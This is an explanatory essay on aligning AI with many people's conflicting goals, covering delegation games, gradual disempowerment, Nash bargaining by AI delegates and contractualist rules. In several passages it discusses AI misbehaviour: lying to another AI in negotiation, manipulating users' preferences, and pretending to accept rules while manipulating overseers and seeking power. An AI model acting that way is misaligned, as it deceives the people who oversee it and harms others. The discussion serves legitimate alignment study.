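Developers could avoid combining people's goals by giving each person or organisation an AI aligned with them alone. If Ana and Ben each had their own AI, nobody would have to choose a voting rule or compare the strength of their preferences. Companies already sell assistants that work roughly like this. If these assistants all worked perfectly, everyone who had one would get what they asked for.

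### Serving the operator and serving everyone else

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, with an AI's operator, from social alignment, with everyone the AI affects. In their example, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people using a social network, and it also makes users more politically polarised. In one version of the story, this dismays Mark, who gave the system too narrow a goal, so direct alignment has failed. In the other, he finds out and carries on, so the system is doing what he wants and only social alignment has failed. The software could be identical in both cases, so an engineer couldn't tell which kind of failure it was without knowing what Mark wants.

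Economists call the polarisation an externality. Korinek and Balwit say an AI imposes an externality when it affects other people who haven't agreed to it and aren't compensated. Examples include intrusive surveillance and automation that lowers other people's wages. Externalities can also be good, as when a research tool leads to discoveries that help many people besides its developer. An AI can be socially aligned even if it harms some people, as long as the balance of benefits and harms is one society would choose.

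Korinek and Balwit accept that Arrow's theorem rules out a complete answer, in general, to the question of what society would choose, so they settle for a partial one. If people agree that A is better than B and C but disagree about B and C, a socially aligned AI must not choose B or C over A. Larger groups agree on less, so this requirement is weakest for humanity as a whole, where it covers things like avoiding human extinction. Korinek and Balwit would also accept near-universal agreement, which could allow preference cycles, but only long ones. If 95% agreement is enough, a cycle needs at least 20 options.

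If an AI's operator cared about everyone equally, direct and social alignment would be the same. But Korinek and Balwit warn that such an operator would become a dictator if he misjudged what society wanted, or if society changed its mind.

### Two obedient AIs and a heating bill

Suppose Ana and Ben move into a smaller flat and split the electricity bill equally. Each has an AI that controls the heater in their own room. Turning up a heater adds £40 to the monthly bill, and the extra warmth is worth £30 to the person in that room. The table shows how many pounds each person gains or loses compared with leaving both heaters low.

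| | Ben's heater low | Ben's heater high |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's heater low | Ana 0, Ben 0 | Ana −20, Ben +10 |
| Ana's heater high | Ana +10, Ben −20 | Ana −10, Ben −10 |

Ana pays only half the cost of her own heating, so turning up her heater gives her £30 of warmth for £20, a gain of £10 whatever Ben does. If she cares only about her own comfort and money, an AI that serves her perfectly will turn the heater up, and Ben's AI will do the same for him. Each then pays £40 more for warmth worth £30. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had.

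The result breaks the unanimity condition, because Ana and Ben would each prefer both heaters low. A single AI that added up their utilities would have left the heaters low. So two separate AIs produce a collective result even without an aggregation rule.

If Ana cared about Ben's money more than half as much as her own, her AI would leave her heater low. But the same concern for others has less effect in larger groups. If 100 tenants shared one bill, turning up her heater would cost Ana only 40p. She would have to care about each neighbour's money about three quarters as much as her own before her AI left the heater low.

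Ana and Ben could install separate meters, or agree that anyone who turns up a heater pays the other £20. Korinek and Balwit recommend taxes of this kind for activities that are harmful in excess but not bad enough to ban, and the revenue can go to the people harmed. The two AIs might also learn to cooperate, since they face the same choice every month and each can turn its heater up if the other does, but this is much harder among millions of strangers.

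Korinek and Balwit also want society to impose some norms directly on AI systems. They point out that a lending algorithm is easier to check for bias than the separate decisions of many loan officers. Under a norm imposed this way, Ana's AI might refuse to run up Ben's bill even if she told it to. This could be a good rule, but her AI would then no longer serve her alone.

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) distinguishes two ways things can go wrong when people's AIs interact. In a failure of control, an AI doesn't do what its own user wants. In a failure of cooperation, the AIs don't work well together. Ana and Ben lose money through a failure of cooperation, since each has perfect control over their own heater.

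### Counting the people and the AIs

Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) classifies cases by how many people delegate a task and how many AIs they delegate it to, in that order.

| | One AI | Several AIs |
|---|---|---|
| One person | Single/single: Ana asks her assistant to book a train | Single/multi: Ana has separate AIs for her heating, her savings and her email |
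| Several people | Multi/single: three flatmates share a robot | Multi/multi: Ana and Ben each have an AI that controls a heater |

An institution can count as one person here if it is organised well enough for an AI to treat it as one. Critch and Krueger leave open when an institution meets this condition, a question close to the one List and Pettit tried to answer about group agents.

Critch and Krueger think solving the single/single case would soon create the multi/multi one. Once a powerful AI serves one person well, outsiders will want some control over it, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also sell copies for profit, while rivals try to build their own. Many AIs will then act for many people, although their designers worked out only how each should treat its own user. Critch and Krueger add that success with single users could make competing companies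 more willing to release powerful systems, and so make a race between them more dangerous.

Behaviour that is safe when one AI does it may not be safe when all of them do it at once. Critch and Krueger compare shutting down many AIs together to all the doctors in a hospital taking a sick day on the same day. They also mention the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which they attribute to trading programs used by competing investors.

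On a more optimistic view, people who have reliable AIs can solve these problems by ordinary means, such as treaties. Engineers agreed on common standards for the internet without any formal hierarchy, and governments agreed to protect the ozone layer. Critch and Krueger don't predict which view is right, but they argue that researchers should study the multi/multi case before the world needs the answers, because people can't learn from a mistake that kills everyone.

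Critch and Krueger prefer to speak of "delegation" because they find it unclear what alignment means when several people are involved. For example, Ana's and Ben's AIs are each aligned with their user, but together they waste £20 a month. One could call the pair aligned because each AI is, or misaligned because of what they do together. Critch and Krueger suggest it may be easier to agree on what misalignment is, since nearly everyone thinks some outcomes, such as human extinction, are worse than the present.

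### Losing control while every AI obeys

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI seizing power. This could happen even if each AI followed its instructions exactly.

They think these systems serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but mostly because the systems can't run without people. About 60% of American national income goes to workers, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Firms need workers, and workers spend their wages on things they want, so firms produce those things. If AI did almost all the work, most people would lose their wages, and what they wanted would have less effect on what firms made. A firm that insisted on human oversight of every decision would lose business to faster rivals.

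States depend on people for taxes, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes from AI companies to one funded by oil revenue, which has less reason to listen to its citizens. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. An army of AIs perfectly aligned with the government would not refuse, so in this case better direct alignment would remove a protection that people have now.

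Culture has had a similar safeguard. Ideas that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities. If AIs could create and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful idea could survive without human believers.

Using one of these systems to correct another may only move the problem from one to the other. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can afford what they need, but they rely on the state for that income and the state no longer depends on them.

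Nobody in this account has to intend the result. A manager who replaces ten clerks with an AI keeps all the savings for her firm, while the loss of workers' influence is spread across society. Ana was in a similar position when she kept all the warmth and paid half the bill. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people control a shrinking share of the economy but may be richer than today, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't afford land, energy or food.

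One reply is that new technology has usually made people better off. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people with other useful work, so firms and states still needed them. This answer is good if AI comes to do almost everything people can do. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. If progress stopped while many jobs still needed people, those people would keep some of their leverage.

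The comparison with oil states also has exceptions. Norway has earned a great deal from oil and is still a democracy. But it was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs its citizens as workers and officials, so it is limited evidence about a state that doesn't need its citizens at all.

Another reply is that AIs that really served their users would warn them and help them act together. Ana gains nothing by turning down her heater alone, but she gains by signing an agreement that also binds Ben. Similarly, voters could support a law that taxed AI revenue or required human oversight, even if each of their employers would rather automate. Kulveit and colleagues suggest such laws but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule costs firms, the more they gain by getting around it, and countries that hold back may fall behind those that don't. So people would have to pass these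 laws while their votes still had influence, and other countries would have to do the same. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan.

### When an AI changes what its user wants

In that account, people keep their goals but lose the power to pursue them. Mitelut and colleagues worry that AI could change the goals themselves. An AI that aims at its user's approval can get more of it by finding better suggestions or by making the user easier to please. They argue that people may not notice this change in themselves, because experiments in psychology and neuroscience show that we can feel in control of an action when we aren't.

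They simulated a person choosing 10,000 times between four options with the same average reward. Each option's value to the person drifted up and down at random, and without an AI the person kept using all four. The researchers then added an AI that recommended whichever option it expected the person to value most and slightly raised that option's value. Each nudge was only one two-hundredth the size of the random drift, but the person ended up choosing almost nothing else, because the nudges built on one another while the random changes largely cancelled out.

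The AI in the simulation was truthful and had no aims of its own. When it could see only the person's original values, the other options still lost ground, though less severely. The result depends on assumptions that the simulated person has no desire for variety and can't decide to ignore the AI. Real people sometimes get tired of a recommendation. The simulation therefore shows how an obedient AI could narrow someone's life, but not how likely that is.

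Mitelut and colleagues propose that an AI should choose the action with the highest total of two terms:

expected approval of the action + value of the goals that people can still pursue afterwards

The second term includes a penalty for each goal that the action makes harder for someone to reach. Designers could make the penalty so large that no gain in approval would outweigh it. Critics reply that people value having options, so an AI that learned their values would protect their options anyway. Mitelut and colleagues want a separate term because they think such an AI might trade those options away for other things its user approved of.

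The second term covers everyone the action affects, not just the user. To calculate it, Ana's AI would have to add up the value of many people's goals, which requires weights and a common scale. Giving each person a separate AI was supposed to avoid these problems. The penalty also can't protect every option when people compete, since buying Ana the last concert ticket means Ben can't have it. Mitelut and colleagues accept that an AI couldn't know most other people's goals, and suggest that in practice it should check its actions against basic human rights.

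### Could AI delegates bargain for everyone?

Ana's AI could offer to keep her heater low if Ben's AI does the same, and both users would be £10 better off than if both heaters were high. Kulveit and colleagues include AI delegates among their proposals because a delegate could represent a person's interests and keep up with an economy that moves too fast for people. A delegate could also negotiate thousands of small agreements that nobody has time for now.

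Delegates would also have to divide the gains from cooperating. The best-known account of how they might do so is the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. Suppose the two AIs are dividing 10 units of something, and each user values it in proportion to how much they get. If the talks fail, Ana gets *a* and Ben gets *b*. Nash's solution gives Ana the amount *x* that makes this product as large as possible:

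(*x* − *a*) × (10 − *x* − *b*)

If neither has anything to fall back on, the best split is 5 and 5, with a product of 25. A split of 6 and 4 gives only 24. Suppose instead that Ana would get 4 units even without a deal. An equal split then gives (5 − 4) × 5 = 5, but giving Ana 7 and Ben 3 gives (7 − 4) × 3 = 9, the maximum. In effect, Ana first takes her 4, and the two of them share the remaining 6 equally.

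Unlike adding up utilities, this method doesn't need a common scale. If we doubled all of Ana's numbers, every product would double and the best split would stay the same. That split depends on what each side would have without a deal, but not on how they came to have it or how much they need it, so Ben gets 3 whether Ana saved her 4 units or stole them from him.

The same arithmetic applies to a worker and a company that can produce 10 units together, if the worker has no other source of income.

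| What the company can produce with AI instead | Company's share | Worker's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

The worker's share falls as the AI improves, even though her work is as good as before. A delegate that served her perfectly could get her the share shown in the table, but it couldn't make the company need her. Kulveit and colleagues describe this loss of leverage.

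As long as a deal benefits both sides, Ana's share of the 10 units is 5 + (*a* − *b*)/2. Only the difference between the two fallbacks matters, so she gains as much by making Ben's fallback 4 units worse as by making her own 4 units better. If both fallbacks are 0 and she can credibly threaten to leave Ben 4 units worse off without a deal, she gets 7. The same kind of threat allowed 1% of people to demand everything in the parliament of extrapolated people. Ana also gets 7 if both fallbacks are 0 but her AI convinces Ben's AI that hers is 4, so an AI that served only her would have a reason to lie.

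People who take part through delegates don't have to accept a deal that leaves them worse off than no deal, and 3 units are better than none. But a deal can harm people outside it. Ana and Ben's AIs could agree to run a noisy heat pump under Chloe's window. People who had no AI, or nothing that others needed, might never receive an offer, just as cows could be left out of an agreement based on bargaining power.

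People with little power would do better if they had more to fall back on. If a law guaranteed both Ana and Ben 4 units whether or not they reached a deal, the split would again be 5 and 5. An income that doesn't depend on work, or a right that courts enforce, could have this effect. But somebody has to decide how large to make the guarantee. Contractualist alignment would look for a rule that both could accept without relying on the advantages they already have. If their AIs bargained over the guarantee instead, Ana's would start from her 4 units and Ben's from nothing.

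## Can agreed rules replace a shared goal?

Drivers with different destinations can share a road as long as they have rules about who stops at a junction. One driver may want those rules for her safety, while another only wants to avoid a fine. Contractualist alignment applies the same idea to AI. It looks for rules that people with different aims could agree on, or that none of them could reasonably reject, instead of a goal that everyone shares.

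### What is wrong with aiming at everyone's preferences?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that humanity's combined preferences are a bad target for AI, even though Harsanyi's theorem seems to recommend them.

One problem is that the preferences people state don't measure how well their lives go, or what is right. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can write copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their answers leave out what authors would lose. Similarly, if most annotators don't recognise anti-semitic tropes, they will label hateful answers as harmless, and a chatbot trained on the majority's labels will learn to give such answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto in the first case. In the second, developers could ask the people most exposed to the harm, who also tend to know most about it.

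*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar complaint about learning from what people do. Someone who scrolls through a social network for hours out of addiction leaves the same record as someone who enjoys it. But a person who wants AI to maximise everyone's welfare could accept this criticism and ask for better data.

The second argument is that people's values may not be comparable. Ben couldn't compare a job abroad with staying near his father, and comparing his loss with Chloe's is harder still. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't say that such comparisons are always impossible. If someone avoids some discomfort by refusing to wear a mask and makes another person severely ill, the illness plainly counts for more. But they argue that this judgement comes from a view about what matters, which utility theory doesn't supply.

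Third, no AI could do the calculation, which would require inferring the preferences of billions of people, predicting the future and coordinating the world's production. Economists made this objection to central planning long ago, and markets can sometimes solve such problems with exponentially less computation. This is a good reason not to let one AI plan everything, but total welfare could still be the standard, because an AI that cared about welfare could see the same problem and leave most decisions to markets and individuals.

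The last argument for rules is that nobody who could build an impartial AI for all of humanity has much incentive to. Even a company with a public mission needs investors and has to obey the government of the country it works in. If a company did try, it would gain enormous power, and everyone else would have to trust it not to build in its own values. This is the strongest of the four arguments, because rules require less of developers. A company that cares mainly about itself may still accept a limit if its rivals accept it too.

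### A different rule for each role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing the single target with separate norms for each role that an AI fills, negotiated by the people it affects. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant. In their sketch, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what its user wants. If Ben asks about the job abroad, it helps him understand the choice without pretending to know which option is better. It lets his values change over time but doesn't manipulate them. It also respects other people, so it might talk an angry user out of hurting someone, and would refuse if he asked for direct help.

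They think developers already do something like this without saying so. Annotators in RLHF usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless. These judgements are about what makes a good answer from an assistant, and have little to do with what the annotators want for their own lives.

Norms for a role also require less information. A self-driving car has to be able to apply traffic law, but it doesn't need data on what each pedestrian values most. And people can argue about a proposed norm without understanding how engineers train a model.

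In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) give another reason for separate norms. A mildly offensive joke may be fine from an AI that helps comedians write, but not from one that answers a company's support line. A single system used everywhere must suit the least forgiving audience, so it becomes bland. They would let communities adapt AI systems to their own norms, within limits that the wider society sets.

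### One model, several outlooks

Two users of the same assistant can still want different things from it, as the annotators did when they disagreed about lending money to a brother. Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to serve both, and it has three main forms.

- Overton pluralism: the model sets out all the reasonable views in one answer, so anyone who asks about the loan reads the case for it and the case against.
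- Steerable pluralism: the model answers from whatever outlook the user chooses, such as that of a cautious accountant or a devout Muslim.
- Distributional pluralism: the model's answers vary in the same proportions as opinions in some population.

Steerable pluralism needs the least collective decision-making, since each user can choose an outlook for her own affairs. People would still have to decide together which outlooks to rule out and how far a user may steer the model when its actions affect others. Overton pluralism needs a shared view of which opinions are reasonable, since an answer about vaccines, for example, shouldn't include every theory. Distributional pluralism needs a decision about whose opinions to match, which is the boundary problem again.

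All three work best for advice, because different people can receive different advice. They help much less when an AI has to make one decision for everyone, such as where to put the stops on a new bus route.

### Could people who disagree accept the same rules?

Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that evidence and reason probably won't bring everyone to accept one moral theory, a point he made again later with Ghazavi. He takes this point from the political philosopher John Rawls, along with a possible solution called an overlapping consensus, in which people may agree on a rule for a particular subject for quite different reasons.

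Human rights are Gabriel's main example. Some people support them because they think human life is sacred, others because they see rights as a contract between citizen and state, and others because rights have a good record of preventing harm. However, the rights with the widest support, such as the right not to suffer violence, only rule out certain actions, so they don't settle which goals an AI should put first. Rights to food or health care would give it more guidance, but fewer people accept them.

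People can also agree on a principle's wording but disagree about its meaning. Gabriel discusses a review of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, which found that they were converging on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. But the guidelines differed on what the principles meant and how to apply them. One person may think fairness requires only that an AI has no harmful bias, while another thinks it also governs who profits from AI. More of the guidelines came from companies than from any other source, and people from Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little part in writing them.

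Gabriel's second approach is to ask what people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", if they didn't know their own beliefs or place in society. He expects them to want AI to be safe and to rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he thinks they would want opportunities for human control and would oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. A strong version of the last principle requires AI to bring the greatest benefit to the worst off. Yet Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment to argue for giving everyone's utility equal weight, which can favour a large gain for the rich over a small one for the poor. So the veil removes one kind of bias, but people behind it could still disagree about how much risk to take.

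Leibo and colleagues doubt that people will converge even on a few basic principles. They point out that some cultures put sacred values above survival. Even a plan to prevent human extinction, which sounds uncontroversial, requires deciding which sacrifices are acceptable and who makes them. They also don't think societies depend on shared values. In a working legislature, members who disagree about almost everything still pass laws because they follow the same procedures.

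### Five appointments at eight o'clock

Suppose Ana's doctor releases 40 appointments every morning at eight. Ana isn't sure when she will be free, so she tells her AI assistant to book five and cancel four later. The assistant can do this in a second, while other patients are still waiting on the phone. The doctor's office has no rule against it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that an assistant may promote its user's interests as long as it doesn't impose unreasonable costs on others. Nobody has negotiated a norm about appointments, so the assistant would have to work out what the patients and the surgery would agree to if they discussed it. Ana could hardly accept a rule that let every patient book five, because eight people would take all 40 appointments and she might not be one of them. The assistant would probably book one, tell her why, and offer to change it if her plans changed.

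Leibo and colleagues would have the assistant start from how people behave at this surgery. If patients there never hold more than one appointment, it would book one. If there is no such custom, it might book five, and learn from complaints or a penalty not to do it again. The surgery, the company behind the assistant and a regulator could each set limits too.

The first assistant protects the other patients from the start, but it may invent a rule that nobody at the surgery wants. Perhaps the receptionist likes cancellations because she can give the freed appointments to urgent cases. The second assistant is less likely to make that mistake, but some patients may go without an appointment while it learns.

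### What makes a rule legitimate?

Suppose the surgery's manager limits everyone to one booking and consults nobody first. The assistant should presumably follow her rule, but these theories differ on why it is legitimate.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it matters whether the people affected could fairly agree to the rule. They lean towards a demanding version of this test, in which the manager must be able to justify the rule to each patient on grounds that none could reasonably reject. She probably can, since the limit burdens each patient only slightly and leaves more appointments for everyone else.

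Gabriel distinguishes between a principle being justified and being legitimate. The veil of ignorance may show that a principle is justified, but a vote can show that people have endorsed it, which gives it further authority. He thinks this endorsement may be unnecessary for weaker forms of AI but necessary for systems that make decisions for a country or the world. The manager therefore needs a vote less than the developer of a powerful AI does.

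In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) reject two common targets for alignment, human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless". They argue that both give too little guidance when an AI deals with several parties, and that neither adequately accounts for the need to justify the AI's actions to the people they affect. Instead, they think AI should follow principles that result from fair processes, and that these principles can vary with the context. Patients who can't use a booking app might object that the manager's process gave them no say, even if they have no complaint about the limit itself.

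Gabriel and Keeling describe alignment as the fair treatment of claims, and some claims are stronger than others. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk at the AI & Humanity Lab, draws on the philosopher John Broome to argue that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and that this can require some randomness. If two patients want the last appointment and one has a claim three times as strong, a lottery could give her a 75% chance and the other patient 25%. A system that maximised total benefit would choose the stronger claim every time, so people with slightly weaker claims could lose thousands of decisions in a row. But few people would want a lottery when one claim is much stronger, such as when one patient has a suspected heart attack and the other has a sore throat.

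Leibo and colleagues argue that a society can function even when many of its members only act as if they agreed. People may obey a rule because they trust the process behind it, because the state enforces it, because they gain from it, or out of habit. This convincingly explains why rules last, but unjust rules can last too, as caste systems have. Leibo and colleagues say they are not relativists, because we can rigorously study how well different institutions manage conflict. That gives them a reason to criticise a society that is falling apart, but it is harder to see how it helps them criticise a stable one that treats a minority badly.

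Edelman and colleagues add that institutions may undermine a good rule for an AI. The company that makes Ana's assistant, for example, may earn more if its users get the first five appointments. In the paper's example, a person's wish for meaningful connection becomes "daily active users" to a platform and "quarterly revenue" to the market. Edelman and colleagues therefore want to align AI and institutions with people's values at the same time, using "thick" models of value. These would record why people care about something and separate lasting values from impulses. People could then trace a new rule back to values they had already endorsed. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that this work is still mostly theoretical.

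Current methods fall short of all these standards, except perhaps Leibo and colleagues'. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue that crowdsourcing, RLHF and written constitutions can't give an AI's answers to controversial moral questions sufficient justification or political legitimacy. The experiments in consulting the public have the same weakness.

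### Isn't choosing rules just another kind of aggregation?

People who disagree about goals will disagree about rules too. Suppose the flatmates consider three rules for their robot: take turns, follow the majority, or help whoever would do worst. Ana ranks them in that order. Ben prefers the majority rule, then helping whoever would do worst, then turns. Chloe prefers helping whoever would do worst, then turns, then the majority rule. The result is a Condorcet cycle, as it was when they ranked the jobs. Gabriel accepts that a vote on principles may run into the paradoxes of social choice.

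Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that agreeing on norms is still much easier than agreeing on a scale for ranking every outcome and comparing everyone's preferences. People also don't need to agree where an AI hardly affects outsiders, because each person can use their own. Disagreement is most dangerous where AIs seriously harm others, and there Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope people will at least negotiate minimum safety standards.

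Negotiation also lets people change one another's minds. Edelman and colleagues point out that a ranking can record that one group puts free speech above limits on harmful speech and another does the opposite, but not that the first group cares about finding the truth and the second about human dignity. The groups would need to discuss those values to find a rule that respects both.

Contractualism also differs from majority voting by giving a minority grounds to refuse the outcome. If 60% of people voted to let AI exploit the other 40%, the 40% could reasonably reject the rule. But if every objection counted as a veto, a single stubborn person could block anything. Someone has to decide which objections are reasonable, and people will disagree about that moral judgement too. Contractualism therefore still requires aggregation, though it reduces the number of questions that people have to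 settle together.

### What happens when the rules run out?

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) argues that general principles rarely settle how they should be applied. It cites evidence that in a substantial share of the comparisons used to train AI, the principles conflict or don't favour either answer. The AI's behaviour then depends on how it interprets the principles. This interpretation may show only in the answers the AI gives after release, so an audit of a fixed set of other answers can miss it.

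An AI can badly misinterpret even a simple rule. Edelman and colleagues mention AI moderators that apply a rule against slurs so literally that they defeat its purpose, banning members of minorities for using slurs they have reclaimed.

Defenders of contractualist alignment reply that human laws and contracts have gaps too, and that courts fill them by asking what a rule is for. An AI could do the same, and consult people when it was unsure. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest that impartial deliberation could help to identify principles for AI and guide an AI's moral reasoning.

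Critics answer that our rules work only because the people who follow them have human habits and limits. For instance, anyone may write to their member of parliament, and this causes no trouble because writing a letter takes time. An AI could write a million letters in a few hours without breaking the rule. To see why it shouldn't, it would need a broad understanding of what people want from politics, which may be almost as hard to learn as human values in general.

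The reply is that most AI systems will help people in existing roles for some time, so societies can adjust their norms as problems appear. That is reasonable if AI changes the economy over decades. If the change happens within a few years, people may still be arguing about one problem when the next arrives. Edelman and colleagues themselves warn that democratic feedback and regulation take years or decades, while technology changes much faster.

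### Do the strong write the rules?

Nash's solution gave Ana 7 of the 10 units because she had more to fall back on than Ben. In negotiations over rules for AI, a large company would have the same advantage over a worker its product may replace.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that an agreement can benefit everyone and still be unfair. One option they mention is to measure the gains from a starting position that was itself fair, which would rule out unfairly gained advantages. Another is to ask what each person could reasonably reject, however much power they have. If Ben can reasonably reject anything less than half, the split is 5 and 5.

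But Ana would then get 2 units less than she could have got by bargaining, so she would need a reason to accept. Supporters of contractualist alignment say that it is realistic because self-interested developers would gain from it, but the fairer the terms are, the less the most powerful developers gain.

Hypothetical agreement avoids the problem in theory, since a company's real power doesn't affect what people would agree to on fair terms. But the company that builds an AI decides how the AI works out what people would agree to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that technical work won't be enough, and call for democratic bodies with legitimate authority over AI. They write that if we want AI to follow standards we would endorse together, we had better make sure that "a 'we' exists to endorse them". So their proposal requires people to build some of the institutions that a group agent would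 have, even though it doesn't require humanity to have a goal.

### Would rules hold a very capable AI?

A capable enough AI might follow every rule and still do great harm, just as a trading program can obey the letter of financial regulations while exploiting the market. It might also manipulate the people who write and enforce the rules, or pretend to accept the rules until it was strong enough to ignore them.

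Leibo and colleagues answer that the greatest danger is one person, company or AI gaining overwhelming power. They would spread authority over many overlapping bodies, so that no single body could take control, and design feedback methods that grow stronger when someone tries to manipulate them. The aim is sensible, but they don't describe a method that would do this against an AI far more capable than its overseers.

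Some contractualists also hope that good rules would forbid seeking power without limit. If everyone did it, they would exhaust shared resources or fight over them, so nobody would want it as a general rule. An AI that acted only on rules it could want everyone to follow would therefore limit the power it sought. This is a conjecture, and it may fail for an AI that could defeat all its rivals and had no reason to care what would happen if they behaved the same way.

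An AI that only pretends to be aligned threatens any approach, including one that aims at humanity's combined preferences. Developers need reliable training methods whatever target they choose, so the risk of this deception is no reason to prefer a shared goal to agreed rules.

A harder objection is that constraints don't determine what a very capable AI should do with its abilities. Gabriel distinguishes minimalist alignment, which avoids unsafe outcomes, from maximalist alignment, which aligns AI with the best set of values, and notes that a safe AI could still fall far short of what people want. If an AI can work on only one disease at first, a rule against harming people doesn't help it choose between malaria and Alzheimer's. Contractualists can answer that people could also agree on priorities, such as a rule that AI must help the worst-off first. But an AI that followed this rule across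 the whole world would in effect be pursuing a common goal, and it would need a way to compare how badly off different people are.
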